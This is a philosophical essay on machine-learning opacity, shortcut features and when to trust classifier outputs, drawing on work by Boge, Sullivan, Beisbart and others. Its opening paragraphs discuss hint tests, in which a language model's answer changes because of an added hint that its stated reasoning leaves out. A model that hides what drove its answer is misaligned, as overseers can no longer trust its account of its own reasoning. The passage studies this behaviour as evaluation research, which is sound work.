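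A stronger objection is that some of the answers might have changed whatever the added text said. Language models sometimes give a different answer after a trivial change in wording. If that is why an answer changed, the professor's opinion didn't influence it, so leaving the opinion out of the reasoning conceals nothing. Adding neutral text of the same length to the same questions would show how often this happens. If the answers change mainly to the option that the hint favours, sensitivity to wording is unlikely to explain most cases.

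Hint tests also cover only cues that the experimenters chose, and these are easy to put into words. Even if a model's reasoning usually acknowledges a hint such as a professor's opinion, it may not mention a subtle pattern in the wording of a question. When the reasoning does mention a feature that nobody had considered, people can edit the input to test whether the model depends on it.

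## Does trusting an output require knowing which features produced it?

A doctor who receives a pneumonia score from a classifier has to decide whether to act on it, usually without knowing which features of the X-ray produced it. One can argue that the doctor shouldn't trust the score in this situation. The argument has three premises:

1. A model's test score supports trust in its outputs only where the conditions of use resemble those of the test.
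2. Whether they resemble each other in the way that matters depends on which features the model uses.
3. People who don't know these features therefore don't know where the test score still applies.

### How well the premises hold up

Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, explains why a test score supports trust. If a network does well on randomly chosen examples from the same source as its training data, it should do well on other examples from that source. This reasoning doesn't extend to examples from elsewhere, but people can test the model again on those. If a second hospital runs the classifier on 400 of its own patients and it is right about 90% of them, the true figure for patients like these is probably within three percentage points of 90%. The hospital can learn this without knowing which features the classifier uses.

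The second premise is mostly right. Imagine two classifiers that each classify 90% of one hospital's patients correctly from chest X-rays. The first depends on how the lungs look, and the second on a marker that staff print on X-rays from the emergency ward. Another hospital has similar patients but prints no markers, so the first classifier should do about as well there and the second much worse. A third hospital prints the markers but treats many people with scars from tuberculosis, which might mislead the first classifier but not the second. Whether two hospitals are similar enough for a classifier to do equally well at both therefore depends on which features it uses.

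People can't rely on their own sense of similarity either. *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (Boge, 2024) describes experiments that added simulated snow to photographs. Heavier snow hides more of an object from a person, but it didn't generally make a network more likely to misclassify the object. Other researchers found "blind spots", pictures that both people and the network classify correctly but that produce unusual activations inside the network. Small changes to the pixel values turned these pictures into adversarial examples.

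The second premise has an exception. If new cases come from the same source and are collected in the same way as the test cases, the test score should hold for them whichever features the model uses. A camera that inspects one kind of machine part under one lamp may come close to meeting this condition. Hospitals, however, replace their scanners and change their routines, so their new cases can differ from the test cases.

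The third premise is too strong. Suppose hospitals can differ in ten yes-or-no respects, such as whether they print markers. That makes 1,024 combinations, too many to test. If designers know that the model depends on only two of the ten, they need to test just four combinations. Otherwise, they can still test the model at several very different hospitals and learn something about where it works, though they may miss a combination on which it fails.

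Knowing which features produced an output isn't always enough to trust it. A model might predict a disease from whether a doctor ordered a certain blood test. If the hospital starts giving that test to every patient, the feature no longer predicts anything, and people who knew about the feature but not the new policy would still be misled by the model's predictions.

The argument therefore gives people a good reason to find out which features a model depends on before they rely on it under conditions they haven't tested, but it doesn't show that they need to know the features to trust the model under conditions they have tested.

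### What a network learned and how it learned it

The three premises are about what-opacity, Boge's term for not knowing what a network has learned. Boge contrasts it with how-opacity, which is not knowing how the network learns and computes.

Boge considers how a network learns and what it learns to be independent because researchers can study each with its own set of variables. One study, for example, measured how much information each layer of a network carried about the input and the right answer during training. The researchers used dots on a sphere as inputs because what the data represented didn't matter for studying how the network learned. In another study, physicists removed physical quantities from the data to see which ones a network needed. They could ignore how its parameters had changed during training.

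This shows that researchers can make progress on one question without the other, though an answer to one may still help with the other. Stein and Raidl (2026) similarly distinguish prediction opacity from learning opacity in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*. They expect a better understanding of training to also help people understand the finished model, because training produces it.

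Stein and Raidl give three reasons why training is hard to understand. Small differences in the starting parameters can grow, each adjustment affects the next, and the result is sensitive to the training data. These properties are basic to how networks learn, so some learning opacity may be impossible to remove. The first reason fits the earlier evidence that networks that differ only in their random seeds can depend on a feature to different degrees. People can still test a finished network without understanding its training, but they can't assume that a retrained version will use the same features.

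A model is inference-opaque if experts can't tell by inspecting it why it gives a particular output for a particular input. It is training-opaque if they can't tell how its parameters came from the training data. A decision tree with a million questions is inference-opaque because nobody can keep that many questions in mind, but it need not be training-opaque, since each question may come from simple counts that anyone could repeat.

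Inference-opacity is broader than what-opacity, because someone might know that the huge tree depends only on age and blood pressure and still be unable to follow how it combines them. Knowing those two features would already help a great deal with the three premises.

### Networks that recover what physicists knew

Boge's main evidence that networks learn features nobody gave them comes from particle physics. In 2014 Pierre Baldi and colleagues trained networks to sort simulated particle collisions into "signal", which produced a hypothetical heavy particle, and "background", which did not.

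Physicists describe a collision with two kinds of variable. Low-level variables, such as a particle's momentum across the beam, come fairly directly from the detector. High-level variables combine several of these using physical laws. An example is the mass of a particle that decayed before it reached the detector. If it decayed into two particles with energies E₁ and E₂ and momenta p₁ and p₂, its mass m follows from

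m² = (E₁ + E₂)² − |p₁ + p₂|²

in units where the speed of light is 1. Suppose each of the two particles has an energy of 5 and a momentum of 3. If they fly off in opposite directions, the momenta cancel and the mass is 10. If they fly in the same direction, m² is 100 − 36, so the mass is 8. No single measurement reveals the mass, because it depends on how the measurements combine.

When Baldi and colleagues gave a deep network only the low-level variables, it did almost as well as when they added the high-level ones. Simpler methods, such as a network with a single hidden layer, needed the high-level variables much more. Baldi and colleagues concluded that the deep network had learned the physicists' insight from the low-level variables alone.

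Boge mentions two complications. In a second test, with a different type of hypothetical particle, the deep network had less of an advantage over the other methods. And in the first test, a deep network given only the physicists' high-level variables did worse than one given only the low-level ones. The low-level data must therefore have contained something useful that the high-level variables lacked, but the result doesn't show what it was.

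A later study by Chang and colleagues tested particular variables. They weighted the simulated collisions so that every value of the mass was equally common among signal and background collisions, and the mass no longer helped to tell the two apart. In one version of the physics, the network then did no better than guessing. In another, where the new particle interacted differently with left-handed and right-handed particles, the network fell to guessing only when the researchers also removed information about the angles at which particles flew off.

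This is better evidence because it links the network's success to particular quantities, but it doesn't show that the network calculates a mass. Reweighting the collisions also changes how common other measurements are, and Boge thinks the network may have learned to respond to patterns in those. The difference could matter to someone who wants to know where the network will work. A network that calculates the mass correctly might detect a particle of unexpected mass, while one that has memorised patterns typical of the simulated mass might miss it.

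### Right for a reason that nobody can state

The horse Hans gave right answers for a bad reason. Boge describes an opposite possibility, the "Actually Smart Hans Problem", in which a network succeeds because it has found a feature that works well beyond its training data but that people have no concept for. People can then use the network's predictions without understanding why they are right.

In a 2020 competition, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold2 predicted the shapes of about two thirds of the test proteins as accurately as laboratory experiments could measure them. Boge quotes a staff member of the protein-folding game Foldit, who wrote that an earlier version of AlphaFold had improved prediction but hadn't directly increased understanding of how a protein's sequence relates to its structure.

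Researchers did get some idea of what that earlier version used. When the network predicted the distance between two parts of a protein, Integrated Gradients gave high scores to parts in the same local folds as those two, or in neighbouring folds. Biologists could make sense of this because they already knew about such folds. The scores would have been much harder to interpret if the network had relied on a kind of structure that nobody had described.

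An experiment with a network called SciNet has the same limitation. SciNet received a pendulum's past positions, compressed them into three numbers and used these to predict its later positions. One number matched the strength of the spring in the pendulum's equation, another matched the damping, and the third was barely active. The researchers discovered this by plotting the three numbers against the two constants. As Boge points out, they could make these plots because they already knew which constants to try.

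Boge thinks the problem is most likely when scientists explore data without much theory, use a network trained without labels, and come across something that requires a radically new concept. Quantum mechanics required such concepts, and physicists took decades to develop them.

So far this is mostly a warning. People already had concepts for the features in Boge's scientific examples, so these examples can't show that a network has gone beyond human concepts in science. The altered photographs of Ilyas and colleagues come closer, since networks learned features from them that people didn't see as relevant. But those features helped to sort ordinary pictures, which people can already do.

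A model that relies on a shortcut can get the same test score as one that has found a real pattern. Designers who reject every feature they can't understand will avoid some shortcuts but also discard real discoveries, while those who accept every feature that works on the test data will keep both. Testing the model on data from new sources can distinguish shortcuts from discoveries without anyone having to identify the feature. Scientists can sometimes check individual outputs too. For example, a network called SPINN helped astronomers discover four pulsars, which they confirmed by further observation.

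### Evidence that connects the model to the world

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan (2022) argues that the main obstacle to learning from a model is "link uncertainty" rather than opacity. Link uncertainty is a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the thing it is supposed to be about. Sullivan's argument concerns understanding, but it also bears on trust.

In 1971 the economist Thomas Schelling modelled segregation by placing two kinds of coin on a checkerboard and moving any coin with fewer than 30% of its own kind among its neighbours. The board ended up segregated, although no coin needed a majority of its own kind around it. Everyone could see how the model worked, but that didn't show why real cities are segregated. To explain that, researchers needed evidence about how people choose where to live, which they only began to collect many years later.

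Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque:

| Network | Task | Evidence for the link |
|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer classifier | Recognise melanoma in photographs | Strong, because doctors already know that a mole's appearance indicates cancer |
| Deep Patient | Predict 78 diseases from medical records | Partial, because it is often unclear why a record predicts a disease |
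| Face classifier | Guess sexual orientation from dating-site photographs | Weak, because grooming and photographic habits may explain its success |

Deep Patient did poorly on uncomplicated diabetes, which its designers had expected to be easy. They suspected that routine check-ups were the cause. Doctors test nearly everyone for diabetes, so knowing that a patient has had the test is little help in predicting the disease. Sullivan takes this as a sign that the model relies partly on doctors' decisions to order tests.

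The face classifier distinguished gay from straight men with an AUROC of 0.91 when given five pictures of each person. Its developers thought this supported a theory that hormones before birth influence both sexual orientation and face shape. But they noted that the model also picked up cultural features such as grooming, which have nothing to do with that theory.

These comparisons show that a transparent model may explain little and that people can learn more from one model than from another that is equally opaque. They don't show that the features are unimportant. In two of the three cases, the link is doubtful because the model may rely on test orders or grooming.

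The skin cancer example also assumes that the network depends on the mole's appearance, which needs checking. Doctors know that a mole's appearance is informative, but a particular network may not depend on it. The networks that Le and colleagues trained on pictures of skin cancer depended partly on coloured patches next to the moles, though the medical evidence about moles was just as good in their case.

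Sullivan partly agrees, accepting that people should reject a model if it relies on a proxy such as a snowy background. Sullivan thinks saliency maps can usually give people the rough knowledge they need to tell. The experiments with planted cues suggest that this is too optimistic, since maps often highlighted a tag or watermark whether or not the network had learned to rely on it. Editing the inputs would be a better way to find this out.

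### Is a good record enough?

The philosopher Juan Durán defends computational reliabilism, the view that people are justified in believing an output if a reliable process produced it, even if nobody can follow the process. Evidence of reliability can include formal checks of the software, comparisons with real measurements, a history of success and the judgement of experts. On this view, a doctor can justifiably believe the output of a classifier with such a record without knowing which features produced it.

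People trust many other things without knowing how they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew its mechanism, because experience had shown that it was effective.

A process is reliable only under certain conditions. Before Pfungst's tests, Hans's excellent record was a good reason to expect more right answers when the questioner knew them, but not when Hans was alone with a card. Someone who didn't know that Hans was watching the questioner's head had no way to see why this difference should matter.

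Durán's view can accommodate this, because varied tests are part of the evidence it asks for. If people had tested Hans in many ways, they would have found his failures even without identifying the cue. The value of a track record therefore depends on how varied the tests were. But people who don't know which features produced an output have to guess which variations to try.

Duede is less willing to rely on a network's past accuracy, arguing that it gives some support to the network's outputs but usually falls short of the standard of proof in most scientific disciplines. That seems right for a claim about how nature works, but less clearly so for a medical test, since doctors mainly need to know how often the test is right about patients like theirs.

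### Human experts can't always name their cues either

People can recognise a friend's face without being able to say which features they used. The people who questioned Hans didn't know they were moving their heads. If we trust an experienced radiologist who can't fully explain a diagnosis, it may seem unfair to demand more of a network.

This is a good reply to anyone who demands a complete account of every output. But people know from long experience roughly when human perception fails, such as in poor light or after a night without sleep, and they can expect one radiologist to fail in much the same conditions as another. They have less reason to expect a network's failures to follow the same pattern. Boge imagines a wanted criminal who gets past a police officer by putting on a tiny bit of make-up. We would think something was wrong with the officer, but comparably small changes can make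 a network misclassify a picture.

The contrast isn't absolute. Boge mentions experiments in which people could often predict the wrong label a network would give to an altered picture, so its mistakes weren't completely alien to them. Boge replies that the experiments used only a selection of the possible altered pictures, and that others fool networks in ways people can't predict.

A radiologist who sees an unfamiliar kind of scan can say so and ask for help, whereas an ordinary classifier gives a score to any image of the right size. But the classifier is far easier to test, because it can score 10,000 edited versions of the same X-ray, which nobody could ask a radiologist to do.

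### Believing an output and explaining it

Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, separates two things that are easy to run together. A scientist may have good reason to believe a network's prediction and still have no explanation of why the predicted event happens. Beisbart writes out the reasoning behind a prediction as a short argument. Applied to an X-ray, it would look like this:

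1. The X-ray has these pixel values.
2. The network's function turns such pixel values into correct diagnoses.
3. Therefore the patient has pneumonia.

A good track record is evidence for the second premise, and someone who accepts both premises can accept the conclusion. But the second premise doesn't mention a law, a cause or a mechanism, so the argument doesn't explain the pneumonia. The network may contain an explanation, but its users typically can't tell whether it does.

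Beisbart contrasts this with conventional weather simulations, which use the Navier-Stokes equations for the motion of fluids. Networks trained in 2021 with almost no knowledge of meteorology predicted the weather nearly as well as one of the best conventional models, and later networks did better than such models. On accuracy alone, people have as much reason to trust the networks as the simulations. But the equations also hold for fluids in very different conditions, so people have more reason to trust a simulation of weather that nobody has recorded than a network's prediction of it based on past weather.

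Sometimes researchers can find the explanation inside a network. One team trained a network on the movements of planets and showed that it had learned Newton's law of gravitation. But they had designed certain parts of the network to stand for forces between bodies and had built in two of Newton's laws of motion. Beisbart describes this as "explanation in, explanation out".

Beisbart thinks Sullivan has identified the wrong obstacle to this kind of understanding. Link uncertainty can be low, because there is strong evidence that a model tracks real correlations, while nobody knows whether the model contains an explanation. Beisbart agrees more with Boge, but adds that an explanation inside a network counts only if the network depends on it to produce its output, not merely if it can be decoded from the network.

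So many philosophers who disagree about whether opacity matters have different goals in mind. Scientists who want to explain a disease need to know what the network has found. A doctor who only has to decide whether a patient has the disease can rely on a network with a good record on relevant cases.

### When people can check the result another way

Duede argues that opacity does little harm when researchers use a network only to decide where to look. In one example, mathematicians wanted to know whether the geometry of a knot was related to its signature, a number that summarises part of its structure. They trained a network to predict the signature from geometric measurements, and it was right 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. This persuaded them that the two were related. They then used gradients to find the three measurements that most affected the network's error, and used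 those to formulate a conjecture.

Gradients can mislead, but that doesn't matter here because a proof doesn't rely on the network. A bad hint would have wasted some of the mathematicians' time, but it would not have led them to accept a false theorem.

Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, concludes that opacity reduces scientists' control over their work only for some goals. In cancer research, models that predict well from genetic data tend to use so many features that biologists can't turn them into a description of how a cancer develops. But biologists also want to sort tumours into types, and there they can compare the model's answers with clinical and laboratory measurements.

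Such comparisons are useful, but they are still tests, so the first premise applies to them. If all the tumour samples of one type came from the same laboratory, the outputs of a model that had learned to recognise the laboratory would still match the clinical measurements. Ratti acknowledges that shortcuts are hard to anticipate, partly because the features a model uses may not match any human concept.

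Ratti also warns that biologists' tools can influence their goals. If the best models can sort tumours but not explain them, biologists may come to prioritise sorting, though they have traditionally seen explanation as the aim of their field.

A hospital is often in a worse position than the mathematicians. Doctors use a classifier because a definitive test would be slow, expensive or risky, so they can't use that test to check every output. They could still give it to a random sample of patients, such as one in 50. They would eventually notice if the classifier became less accurate, though perhaps only after it had misdiagnosed many people.

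### What explanations do to people's trust

Showing people an explanation may not help them in practice, even if knowing the features would help in principle. In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published a randomised experiment in *JAMA* with 457 American clinicians. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

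For some patients, the clinicians also saw an AI model's predictions. Some of the models were deliberately biased, such as one that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians received explanations as heat maps drawn over the X-rays. The table shows how their accuracy changed, in percentage points.

| Model | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
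| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased models did much more harm than the standard ones did good, and the explanations didn't significantly reduce the harm. The experiment measured the difference between the two groups too imprecisely to rule out a modest benefit.

These heat maps did contain a warning. For the age-biased model, they highlighted areas of low bone density, which is common in old people and is not a sign of pneumonia. To act on this warning, clinicians would have had to notice that the highlighted area was irrelevant, work out that the model might be using age, and disregard its prediction. The experiment used written cases, and clinicians who worked with the same model for months might get better at this, or they might stop looking at the maps.

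The people who judged dog-breed classifiers for Adebayo and colleagues had a similar problem. They clearly rejected the faulty model only when they had been warned about cues the model might use and had also been given explanations based on named concepts.

Designers and hospitals can test a classifier for shortcuts before doctors use it, by editing X-rays and comparing results across sites. They can then tell doctors when it is unreliable, for example on films from portable machines. Doctors probably can't be expected to discover a shortcut from a heat map while treating a patient.
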